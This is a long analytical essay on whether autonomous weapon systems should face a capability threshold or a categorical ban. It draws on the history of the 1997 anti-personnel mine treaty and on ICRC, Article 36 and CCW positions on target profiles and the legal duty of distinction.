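# How Well Must a Machine Tell Combatants from Civilians Before It May Decide to Kill?

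## What it means for a machine to discriminate between targets

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Most states have banned them under a 1997 treaty, chiefly because a mine explodes in the same way under a soldier, a farmer or a child. Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are a wider category of weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Some can distinguish between kinds of target to some degree. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about what the mine ban implies for such machines. States could permit them once they discriminate well enough, or ban them however well they discriminate. Diplomats now have to settle the matter in some form. On 21 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), 128 states agreed to begin drafting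 an international instrument on lethal AWS over the next two years, which fell well short of the binding ban many of them wanted.

Someone buries a pressure mine under a footpath and leaves. Weeks later, a person steps on it and it explodes, as it would have under anyone else. On a similar path, someone launches a small armed drone. Its camera feeds a classifier, which is software trained to sort images into kinds, and the drone strikes any person the classifier labels an enemy fighter. Neither the person who laid the mine nor the person who launched the drone knows who will die, or when. But unlike the mine, the drone classifies a person before striking and can detect someone without killing them, and the disagreement is over how much that extra step should matter.

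### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

Bodies that agree on little else define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) in much the same way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives one version. After a human activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound. The weapon applies force if the reading matches a target profile, which is a general pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle. Artificial intelligence may do the matching, but so can a spring or a fuse. Under this definition, a weapon is not an AWS merely because it navigates autonomously or can lock on to a target that a human has already picked.

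A German anti-tank mine from the Cold War shows how simple a profile can be. Sauer's *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024) describes the mine, called PARM, which stands beside a road and fires a warhead into the flank of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road. The mine fires when a vehicle squeezes the cable hard enough to dim the light inside, as a tank does but a car does not. The profile is therefore a certain pressure at a certain spot, and Sauer notes that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might produce the same pressure.

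States have mostly declined to treat a weapon's target as chosen by humans just because an engineer wrote the target profile and a soldier chose where to use the weapon. They negotiate on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) through a Group of Governmental Experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A draft from that group, the CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), provided that a system still counts as a lethal AWS when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished attackers who have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from attackers who have only named a category and left the system to work out which objects belong to it. In the second case, the system remains within the definition. A drone sent out against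 "armed men in this valley" is therefore an AWS, though a human chose both the description and the valley.

### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

The ICRC classes victim-activated mines, which the victim sets off by presence, proximity or contact, as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect something and explode without human intervention. It does not include mines that an operator detonates by command.

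Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agree that the usual definition covers landmines, along with anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors that armies have used for decades. They argue that a definition this broad may work for stating basic norms but confuses most other discussions, and they would add further terms to it as the purpose requires, such as whether a system targets people or objects. They also object to narrower definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, a requirement a mine would hardly meet. Lundgren and Wood read this as demanding a system too unpredictable to pass the legal review that new weapons need. No lawful weapon could then meet the definition, and the debate would be settled in advance.

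Sauer denies that the simplest mines are autonomous. A tripwire mine is either off or on, Sauer writes; it selects nothing, so it cannot discriminate. On this view, anti-tank mines with sensors, such as PARM, do have a crude autonomy. But PARM's cable and a buried pressure plate work similarly, since both respond only to pressure above a certain level. They differ in whether that pressure indicates anything legally relevant. Few things press on a road as a tank does, whereas a person's weight has no bearing on whether that person is fighting.

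Official texts do not resolve the point. The US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, but it also excludes unguided munitions and unarmed platforms, so the exclusion may only reflect how the department divides work among its offices. The CCW group adopted a characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on the law blog EJIL: Talk! It covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal result and without an operator's intervention. A mine engages a target and perhaps selects one, but it is hard to see in what sense it identifies one. In January 2026, the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, had recorded a concern that including "identify" would narrow the definition, but the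 word remained in the adopted text.

Whether a mine counts as an AWS matters mainly because it affects what the mine ban is a precedent for. If a mine is an AWS, most states have already banned one kind of AWS completely, because people set it off with their own bodies. If a mine doesn't select targets, states banned it because it lacks the capacity to select that the drone has, and the precedent leaves room for machines with that capacity. The ICRC builds on the first reading. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit lethal AWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is close to the mine treaty's wording. It then extends the proposed ban to any system whose target profile otherwise represents persons, which would include the drone. Whatever we call a mine, there is no dispute that its discrimination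 capacity is close to nil. Discrimination capacity means how well a weapon's own sensing and processing separates lawful from unlawful targets.

### The duty of distinction

Discrimination capacity, a property of machines, is easily confused with distinction, a legal duty on people. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires warring parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The ICRC stresses that commanders and fighters carry this duty and cannot hand it to a machine. A soldier can fulfil it with a weapon that has no discrimination capacity, such as a rifle, because the soldier judges where to aim. Automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles have only a little discrimination capacity, but militaries generally operate them under supervision and where there are no civilians to hit.

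The user of an autonomous weapon system that can strike people must judge its strikes before anyone knows who those people are. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must be able to vouch for every strike that could follow, throughout the area and period in which it is active. Critics and defenders of these weapons can both accept that a better classifier would make this easier, but they disagree about whether it could ever make it easy enough. Much of that disagreement depends on whom the law protects.

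Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether an act counts as direct participation depends on context and sometimes on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same movements whatever the motive, but a thief who means to sell the weapons commits an ordinary crime and remains protected, while one who means to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers may lawfully attack the second thief while the theft lasts.

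Combatants also gain protection from attack when they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, and this change can take seconds. No single gesture of surrender has universal legal force. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada are among those that treat it as a request to talk. A soldier lowering a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. So a machine that separated soldiers from civilians perfectly would still have only part of the legally relevant ability. The ICRC adds that an army using large numbers of machines that could not recognise surrender or incapacity might breach the separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

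Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. The ICRC describes the practical task as assessing whether the circumstances offer enough indicators to warrant an attack. The Protocol does not bind every state; Turkey, for example, reminded the CCW group in September 2026 that it is not a party, according to the United Nations transcript. A classifier typically returns a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no, and where the presumption applies, it favors holding fire when that confidence falls in the uncertain middle of the range.

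Some objects are easier to distinguish than people. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and remains one from the weapon's activation to its strike. A bus is a military objective only through its use, which can change from carrying troops in the morning to carrying schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It contrasts a weapon that is tuned to an enemy submarine's signature and unlikely to be set off by a merchant ship with one tuned to the utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed and fleeing civilians also drive.

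### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

IHL prohibits both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, and the difference between these prohibitions corresponds to the choice between regulating machines and regulating their use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if no one can direct it at a specific military objective, or if no one can limit its effects as the law requires. This is a judgement on the weapon itself across all the normal or expected circumstances of its use, and a weapon that fails is unlawful everywhere. An indiscriminate attack can involve a lawful weapon, because the fault lies in how the attacker used it in that attack.

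Suppose an officer activates a system built to strike a certain type of troop carrier. The attack may be lawful in open desert where only enemy vehicles are present. The ICRC would class it as indiscriminate if it took place near a road where civilian vehicles could foreseeably match the same target profile. The machine's ability to distinguish targets is the same in both places. Activating the system without knowing what else might trigger it would also be an indiscriminate attack.

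Some machines may fail the stricter test on the weapon itself. The ICRC argues that using a system whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do amounts to firing blind, and that systems that keep learning after activation would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on AWS in general, similarly conclude that weapons that learn in the field would probably be illegal to use and may be worth banning in advance. Both arguments concern unpredictable machines and leave open the harder case of a machine whose makers understand its behaviour well, know its error rate and have judged that rate acceptable.

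### Two ways to be wrong

When a weapon with some discrimination capacity meets a person, there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are errors.

| | The weapon strikes | The weapon does not strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful target** | Correct strike | Error: a lawful target spared |
| **Protected person** | Error: a wrongful strike | Correct restraint |

A wrongful strike is a strike on a person or object that the law protects from attack, whether or not anyone is to blame. Sparing a lawful target breaks no rule of distinction, but it gives up a military advantage, and the spared fighter may go on to kill someone. A mine makes a wrongful strike whenever a protected person steps on it. A weapon that never fired would make no wrongful strikes, but it would be useless. Designers work between these extremes, and with a given set of sensors they can usually reduce one kind of error only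 by accepting more of the other.

Better sensors can ease the trade-off. Sauer imagines a successor to PARM that fires only if an object weighs as much as a Russian T-72 tank, looks like one, gives off its heat and exhaust, and sounds like one. It would not fire at the truck with the pebble, but presumably it would also fail to fire at some real tanks whose crews had altered their outline or muffled their engines. Sauer thinks such a mine would be plainly better than the one armies may already lay, though this judgement covers only weapons against vehicles. Sauer then asks whether false alarms would have to be as rare as one in a million or one in ten million. The number of wrongful strikes at either rate depends on how many protected people or objects the weapon encounters for each lawful target.

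Discrimination is separate from accuracy, which is a weapon's ability to hit what it has selected. The ICRC lists both among the requirements for a lawful AWS. A weapon can discriminate badly because its target profile fits too many things, its sensor misreads, or its software matches the readings to the profile incorrectly. It is inaccurate if the shot then misses the selected target. A mine is extremely accurate because it explodes directly under whoever steps on it. A drone that classifies a farmer as a fighter and delivers its charge within centimetres of him has aimed well but discriminated badly. Harm to bystanders is a third issue. If a strike on a real tank kills a civilian next to it, the weapon selected its target correctly, and the legal question is whether the expected civilian harm was excessive in relation to the military advantage.

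### Threshold or ban

If discrimination is a matter of degree, rule-makers can set a capability threshold, which permits a weapon once it reaches a stated level of performance. They could instead adopt a categorical ban, like the one in the mine treaty, which forbids a class of weapon whatever its performance. There are four main positions on anti-personnel AWS, meaning systems designed or used to apply force to people directly. The ICRC and its allies would ban them outright, however good the classifier. Some would allow a machine to select human targets once it does so at least as well as human soldiers. Others would set a fixed maximum rate of wrongful strikes, regardless of how well humans perform. Still others would set no general threshold and would ask, for each use, whether the commander could lawfully activate that weapon in that place for that length of time.

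## Why anti-personnel mines were banned

Supporters of a categorical ban on machines that target people often take the mine treaty as their model. If states banned mines only because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, their reasoning would not apply to a machine that can. But the treaty's makers also objected to mines for reasons that have little to do with telling combatants from civilians. During the final negotiations, Australia asked for an exemption for mines that would harm only combatants. The conference did not approve it, and its reasons matter to whether the treaty can serve as a model for banning machines that target people.

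### From restricting mines to banning them

Governments first regulated how soldiers used mines. Protocol II to the CCW (1980) required armies to direct mines only at military objectives, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and record the location of pre-planned minefields. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study of how armies had used these weapons in practice, described large gaps in those rules. The rules did not apply to civil wars, where most mine use occurred. They also permitted undetectable mines and did not make anyone clearly responsible for removing mines afterwards. By the end of 1995, only 57 states had joined the CCW, compared with 186 for the Geneva Conventions.

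Hospitals supplied much of the pressure for stronger rules. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995) cites a count by the ICRC's medical director in which mines had wounded 23% of the 14,221 people who sought treatment at four ICRC hospitals between January 1991 and July 1992. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and the ICRC called for a total ban in February 1994. Governments meanwhile renegotiated the protocol. The amended version they agreed in May 1996 set new technical standards, including some for mines that destroy themselves after a set time, but it still allowed anti-personnel mines.

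The CCW works by consensus, so the states that wanted a ban, more than 40 by then, could not get one there. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the drafts. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, but *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reported that the chairman never called a vote. African states, many with mines in their own soil, made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the United States a majority for concessions.

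More than 120 states signed that December, and 164 had joined by 2019, before the recent withdrawals. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Only governments that had already endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote in Oslo, so the treaty is better evidence of what convinced those governments than of what would convince the rest.

### The harm to victims

The ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide to the treaty for general readers, begins its case by arguing that mines do not discriminate, since a mine will maim a child at play as readily as a soldier on patrol. Taken literally, this means that who gets hurt depends largely on who is there, and a mine on ground where only soldiers walk would hit only soldiers. One estimate in *Friend or Foe?* is that soldiers may account for as many as 49% of mine casualties during fighting. The civilian share rises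 steeply once refugees start to go home.

Mines were often more likely to hit civilians than soldiers, because soldiers had ways to avoid them. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in and around Kuwait in 1990 and 1991. Coalition troops ploughed through them or drove round them, and mines caused few if any of their reported casualties. Brigadier Patrick Blagden, who wrote most of *Friend or Foe?* and had helped to clear those minefields, saw no wrecked coalition vehicles there. Most of the wrecks were the cars of Kuwaiti civilians who had tried to flee. He concluded that mines are less effective against people who are better trained and equipped.

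Critics also objected that mines remain dangerous long after a war ends. Mines from the Second World War were still causing casualties in Libya 50 years later. In the mid-1990s a mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear. United Nations teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and militias laid perhaps two to five million that year. These global figures were rough, and at the close of the Oslo conference Finland disputed the common statistics on mine proliferation.

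The damage mines do does not depend closely on how many there are. The people of Mapulenge, a village at the centre of a community of about 10,000 in Mozambique, stayed away for four years because the village was reputed to be heavily mined. A clearance team worked there for three months and found four mines.

Just as many people might have left Mapulenge if the mines there could perfectly distinguish combatants from civilians, unless the villagers had known this and trusted the mines with their children's lives. The mines would also have had to detect the end of the war, because a soldier walking home after a peace agreement looks much as he did the week before but is no longer a lawful target. Better sensors would therefore have addressed part of the complaint about persistence, and mines that reliably stopped working after a few days would have addressed more of it.

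A buried blast mine tears off a foot or a leg and drives soil, plastic and splintered bone up into what is left of the limb. IHL prohibits weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury, even to combatants, and the ICRC argued that designers built these mines to disable people for life. If the ICRC was right, a mine that struck only soldiers would still have been objectionable.

### The evidence from 26 conflicts

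The campaign also argued that mines were of little use to the armies that laid them, and that armies did not follow the rules for laying them. *Friend or Foe?* supplied much of the evidence for both claims. In January 1994 a panel of military experts had unanimously told the ICRC that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and had blamed the civilian toll mostly on irregular forces. There was little historical evidence for this view, so the ICRC commissioned Blagden, a former British combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, to look for some. Geoffrey Best, a military historian, searched the major military libraries for him. Blagden then reviewed 26 conflicts from 1940 onwards, from the North African desert to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. Officers from eight countries met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed his conclusions.

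They found few cases in which anyone had used mines as the law or military manuals required, and none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding a war. Rhodesia's army laid a mine barrier 25 metres wide along its border, and guerrillas dug through it with shovels in about two hours. The army widened it to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but the guerrillas still got through. In Korea, Australian soldiers walked into a minefield that their Canadian allies had neither marked nor recorded, and suffered five casualties. South African engineers found that mines around their own camps shifted in the soil and floated up after heavy rain.

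In the wars between India and Pakistan, disciplined troops laid minefields, often on good farmland that both countries wanted back, and mapped them carefully. Each side shared its maps afterwards, and engineers removed the mines quickly. Reported civilian casualties were negligible. These mines were no better at telling combatants from civilians than the ones in Cambodia, so careful users can evidently make up for a weapon that cannot discriminate at all. Blagden treated the case as almost unique, and it helped that the wars were short and had limited aims.

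Defenders of mines objected. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, wrote to the ICRC, in a letter printed in its study, that Australian troops in Vietnam had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and cleared them before leaving. The US Army maintained that mines save soldiers' lives and multiply the effect of other weapons. *Toward a global ban on landmines* records that in 1994 the US secretaries of state and defence told the Senate that banning American production would get in the way of an effective international "control regime". President Clinton, in a defence that Velin reprints, said that some 37,000 American troops in South Korea faced an army of a million, and that the mines that would slow its advance lay in a strip of land with no villages or civilians.

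The study is stronger on compliance than on military value. Few single weapons would pass the test of deciding a war, and Blagden acknowledged that historians had rarely thought the effects of anti-personnel mines worth recording. A mine that saved a platoon one night in Korea would probably not appear in the sources. The ICRC had also come out in favour of a ban two years before the study. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, had concluded in 1994 that mines could be valuable enough to rule out arms control only on "an especially demanding set of assumptions" about future wars. Ten officers reviewed the study for the ICRC in 2004 and reaffirmed it. They noted that later research did find a role for anti-personnel mines, but one that other weapons and equipment could fill, so it seems fairer to call the mines replaceable than useless.

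Both findings stem partly from the mine's inability to tell people apart. Mines were of limited military value partly because they also injured the soldiers who laid them. Åke Sagrén, who commanded the Swedish army, asked his government to withdraw one type because it was as dangerous to his own troops as to the enemy. A mine that recognised friendly soldiers and civilians would do less harm and be more useful to an army, so weighing its harm against its military value might not lead to a ban.

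Soldiers' failure to follow the rules on mines is harder to fix with better technology. Because mines could not tell combatants from civilians, armies had to rely on fences, maps and guards, which soldiers under fire failed to maintain. According to a United Nations record, the ICRC cited this difficulty when it told the 1996 review conference that only a complete ban would be effective. A machine with good sensors would need fewer fences, but any limits on where and for how long it may be used would still depend on soldiers obeying them under fire.

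### What the drafters deleted and refused

Austria's first draft of the treaty prohibited the use of anti-personnel mines because they were "deemed to be excessively injurious and to have indiscriminate effects". *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that some governments complained that this wording made past users of mines into lawbreakers, and that in the second draft Austria replaced it with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, with no reason given. Maslen and Herby were both in the ICRC's delegation at Oslo, and Herby had helped to edit *Friend or Foe?*, so they were well informed and also committed to the ban.

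The first draft of the ban described mines as indiscriminate, and this language was removed for diplomatic reasons, which gives some support to the view that the ban was about discrimination. But the deletion had a legal effect whatever its motive. If the rule had declared mines indiscriminate, someone could argue that it did not cover a mine that discriminates. The final rule contains no such reason, so a designer cannot avoid the ban by building a mine of that kind. States also avoided declaring mines indiscriminate by nature, which would have made them unlawful everywhere even without a treaty.

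The argument came up again over the preamble. Velin reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not want it to suggest that mines are in principle unable to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and that they lost. The adopted wording is milder than Velin's account implies. The last recital bases the treaty on the principles that the choice of weapons in war is not unlimited, that weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering, and that "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants". It does not state that every possible mine violates the third principle. The preamble opens with the harm mines cause, including dead and injured civilians, blocked economic development and refugees who cannot go home.

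Australia came closest to raising the question of discriminating machines when it proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. Maslen and Herby identify the proposal as conference document APL/CW.2 of 1 September 1997, the day the conference opened, but give neither its text nor the debate on it. The official proceedings were still not public in June 1998, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998). That leaves a one-sentence account, according to which the conference did not approve the exemption, "in part at least" because delegates believed that nobody had such a mine or was developing one.

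This seems to favour the view that the ban depended on the technology of the day, since delegates who thought even a perfect mine unacceptable would not have needed to mention that none existed. But they may have mentioned it to reject the proposal without arguing about principle, or because an exemption for a weapon nobody has works mainly as a loophole, which any manufacturer can use by claiming to have built it. The phrase "in part at least" also implies further reasons, which Maslen and Herby do not give. Australia may not even have had in mind sensors that tell combatants from civilians, since laying a mine where no civilian can go also limits its effects to combatants. However, the remark about mines under development suggests that delegates were thinking of the device itself.

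The rest of the treaty makes little allowance for improved mines. It bans development as well as use, which no humanitarian law treaty had done before, and it permits no reservations. It also covers so-called smart mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. One state asked to keep mines for exceptional threats to its national security, and the others refused because any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. They also refused the United States an exception for Korea, and the Arms Control Association described the rejection of the last American requests as overwhelming. If Clinton was right that no civilians lived among the mines in Korea, telling combatants from civilians was hardly at issue there, but the conference still refused to exempt them.

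A witness before a Parliament of Australia committee defended such firmness by arguing that negotiated "technological fixes" were welcome, but that mines would disappear in the long run only if people came to regard all of them as unacceptable. Australia's government was more cautious. In October 1997 it told the United Nations that it supported a global ban but might review its own suspension of mine use if its security worsened badly. It later joined the treaty.

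### What the treaty left lawful

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It dropped the word "primarily", which came before "designed" in the 1996 protocol and would have let a state claim that a mine had some other main purpose. The definition also excludes anything that a soldier sets off by remote command. A Claymore, a charge that sprays metal fragments in one direction, is therefore banned when fitted with a tripwire but lawful when a soldier holds the trigger, even though the charge and the wounds are the same and the device itself is no better at telling combatants from civilians.

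The difference is that a person decides whether to attack a particular target at a particular moment, so the duty of distinction falls on someone who can carry it out, though they may do so badly. *Friend or Foe?* notes that improvised bombs set off by command or timer, in places such as Northern Ireland and Sri Lanka, usually killed more civilians than soldiers, because the people who planted them cared little whom they hit. Whether the treaty bans a weapon depends on who makes the decision, regardless of how well they make it.

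The ban also left out anti-vehicle mines. They typically take 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to set off, compared with at most about 50 for an anti-personnel mine, so they have a crude target profile that excludes people on foot. But they do not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. One killed all 18 people in a trailer in Mozambique in 1993, and another killed all 19 people on a Land Rover in Angola in 1995. The ICRC explained that these mines threatened civilians less because armies laid fewer of them, they were easier to find and they took more weight to set off. It also found the military case for them easier to understand. If poor discrimination between civilians and the military had been enough for a ban, anti-vehicle mines should have been banned too.

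Many anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Because the device harms people, negotiators had to decide when an anti-vehicle mine becomes an anti-personnel one. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* includes a history of the talks by Stephen Goose, a campaigner who took part. On 4 September the British delegation proposed wording that covered devices that react when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise disturb" it. Norway wanted to add "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and the African states supported Norway, and Britain accepted the word the next day. Australia later asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that anti-vehicle mines which function as anti-personnel mines are banned, and nobody objected.

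Lawyers call this idea the doctrine of the innocent act. A mine that explodes when a passer-by brushes against it counts as an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it, while one that explodes only when someone deliberately interferes with it remains lawful. So the treaty bans anti-personnel mines however well they discriminate, but it does require one device to distinguish accidental contact from deliberate interference. Even a device that could do this would kill a civilian who was trying to clear the mine from a field.

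The negotiators set no figure for how much force or movement an innocent touch involves. Landmine Monitor later complained that few governments had publicly acknowledged the understanding, and listed dozens of mines whose sensitivity it could not judge because it lacked data. In its view, tripwires clearly failed to meet the understanding, as did tilt rods, which stick up from a mine and set it off when pushed over.

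The United States tried to use the same clause for canisters that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. It wanted the anti-personnel mines to count as anti-handling devices, and argued that its system was less dangerous to civilians than some mines the draft allowed. This argument was about performance and may have been correct, since Clinton stressed that the American anti-tank mines destroyed or deactivated themselves after the battle. The other delegations rejected the proposal, and one negotiator told Velin that it was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

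### Discrimination among the reasons for the ban

Set side by side, the munitions show which features the treaty follows.

| Munition | Discriminates | Persists | Targets people | Fired by an operator | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure or tripwire anti-personnel mine | No | Yes, often for decades | Yes | No | Banned |
| Self-destructing anti-personnel mine | No | Briefly, if the mechanism works | Yes | No | Banned |
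| Australia's hypothetical combatant-only mine | Yes, by assumption | Not known | Yes | No | Banned; exemption refused |
| Claymore with a tripwire | No | Yes | Yes | No | Banned |
| Claymore on command | Only through the operator | Not as a mine | Yes | Yes | Lawful |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Vehicles from walkers, but not military from civilian | Yes | No, though it kills occupants | No | Lawful |
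| Anti-vehicle mine that reacts only to deliberate tampering | Tampering from accidental contact | Yes | Only people who tamper | No | Lawful |
| Anti-vehicle mine that reacts to an innocent touch | No | Yes | In effect | No | Banned, on the negotiators' understanding |

The treaty bans every munition in the table that targets people and has no operator to fire it, except the anti-handling device that reacts only to tampering. Persistence does not separate the banned munitions from the lawful ones, since a mine that deactivates within days is banned and an anti-vehicle mine that lasts for decades is not. How well a munition discriminates is only a slightly better guide, because of the trailer and the Land Rover. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the same two criteria as the treaty: the target is a person, and no operator fires the weapon.

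This is weak evidence about motives, because every banned mine that existed in 1997 was also bad at telling soldiers from civilians. Only Australia's mine would have combined the banned features with good discrimination, and it had injured nobody. The campaign probably would not have succeeded without so many civilian casualties, and mines that spared civilians probably would not have caused them. Poor discrimination was therefore probably necessary for the ban, though apparently not sufficient, since anti-vehicle mines were not banned. The law is much clearer than the motives. It bans mines that explode at the presence of a person, so a member state could not lawfully build one even if it recognised enemy soldiers without error.

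The mine ban is a mixed precedent for the drone in the valley. As with a mine, no one decides on each strike, but the drone lands or crashes within hours and does not leave farmers ploughing around it for 50 years. Campaigners who want to ban the drone have had to add a premise. In the foreword to the United Nations (UNODA) volume *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2019), Jody Williams, the founding coordinator of the landmine campaign, argued that humans should not delegate decisions to kill to machines because machines are not moral beings. The ICRC's 1998 guide had made the case against mines without that premise.

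## The case for banning machines that target people

The organisations that want states to ban anti-personnel AWS think a ban would be needed even if sensors improved. They include the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, the British weapons-monitoring group Article 36, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that had 180 member organisations in 2021. They object partly on grounds of dignity and moral responsibility. They also argue that the law requires judgements about people that no machine could make, and the ICRC gives the most detailed version of this argument in its position paper.

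### From activation to strike

A drone sent out against armed men in a valley may strike one man or four, in ten minutes or two hours, so the ICRC requires the launcher to vouch for every possible strike in advance. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, because no human takes part after that. It compares this to the 1996 mines protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

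A person can judge a strike in advance only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the weapon arrives. An enemy radar will still be an enemy radar in two hours. But suppose one of the men in the valley is a soldier on patrol, and so a lawful target, when the drone takes off. An hour later he hears it, lays down his rifle and starts to raise his hands. The judgement of the person who launched the drone was correct when made but is now wrong. A wound can change the soldier's status just as fast. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get treatment, which a sensor could easily mistake for an advance.

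The drone could also misjudge the civilian who steals weapons from a military base, even if nothing changes. His status depends on whether he means to sell the rifles or take them to the enemy. A sharper camera might help the drone see the soldier's hands, but it would not reveal who the rifles are for. The ICRC concludes that such judgements "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a target profile. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

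That conclusion is more cautious than the ban it supports, since a better machine might reduce the risk. The argument from changing status is also weaker than it seems. When the drone strikes, the person who launched it is relying on information that is an hour old, while the drone's is a fraction of a second old. If the drone could recognise surrender, the speed at which status changes would be a reason to let it decide as late as possible. To answer this objection, the ICRC needs its further premise that legal judgements belong to humans, who cannot delegate them to a machine.

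Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rejects the premise that no machine may perform any part of the legal assessment. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular person or object that the weapon is about to hit. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. With an AWS, only the machine can do this, because nobody had identified a particular object at launch. The premise would therefore make every AWS unlawful, including the radar-hunting weapons that the ICRC would permit.

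Sari's own example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition, suggests a reply. The Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. Humans have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, and the weapon recognises them by the emissions that define the category. Sari accepts that this leaves no separate judgement to make about the object's identity. With people such a judgement nearly always remains, because fighters emit no signal that identifies them as fighters. The ICRC could therefore argue that a machine may select targets only where a match settles the legal question. That would be a better argument for its ban than the claim that machines may never take part in legal assessments. The argument would be weaker on a front line where everyone carrying a rifle is an enemy soldier.

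### What a target profile can capture

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes, examines this gap between matching and judging. A soldier who fires a gun applies force at a particular place and time, having decided that the target is there. A mine or an AWS applies force to a kind of thing, wherever and whenever it turns up, so the designer must describe that thing in terms the weapon's sensors can measure. In a pressure mine, "enemy soldier" becomes "weight greater than 10kg", which also describes children and cattle. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes called a profile a "bundle of assumptions" about the world, and said that limits on time and area serve to keep the weapon where those assumptions hold.

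Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) argues that both ways of writing a target profile for people are unacceptable. A machine could target everyone in an area, which would be indiscriminate unless the attacker had kept all civilians out. The campaign doubts that attackers can do this reliably, and the history of minefield fences supports that doubt. It also objects that civilians would then have to stay away from the weapon, although the law makes the attacker responsible for taking care. Alternatively, the machine could pick out certain people by signs such as clothing, behaviour, age or sex, which are poor guides to who may lawfully be attacked. Article 36 recalls the suggestion that the United States assumed "military-age" men to be combatants when it assessed the results of drone strikes. Engineers who trained a classifier on such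 records could build in the same assumption without stating it.

Some proposals would instead train machines to hold fire in certain cases, such as when they detect an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses the presumption of civilian status, because such a machine would spare only those it had learned to recognise as protected. The objection is sound against a machine that fires by default, but has less force against one that fires only on strong positive evidence.

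Article 36 also concedes that existing law might permit a machine that fires at anyone if the attacker has effectively excluded civilians from the area for as long as the machine is active, though states have not explicitly agreed on this. Wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk. But if existing law does permit such machines, a complete ban would be new law, and its supporters would have to defend it as such.

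### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes draft wording that would prohibit some AWS and restrict the rest. States would agree not to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use two kinds. The first is any AWS that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. The second is any unpredictable AWS, meaning one whose user cannot understand, predict and explain what will make it apply force, or cannot predict and limit its effects.

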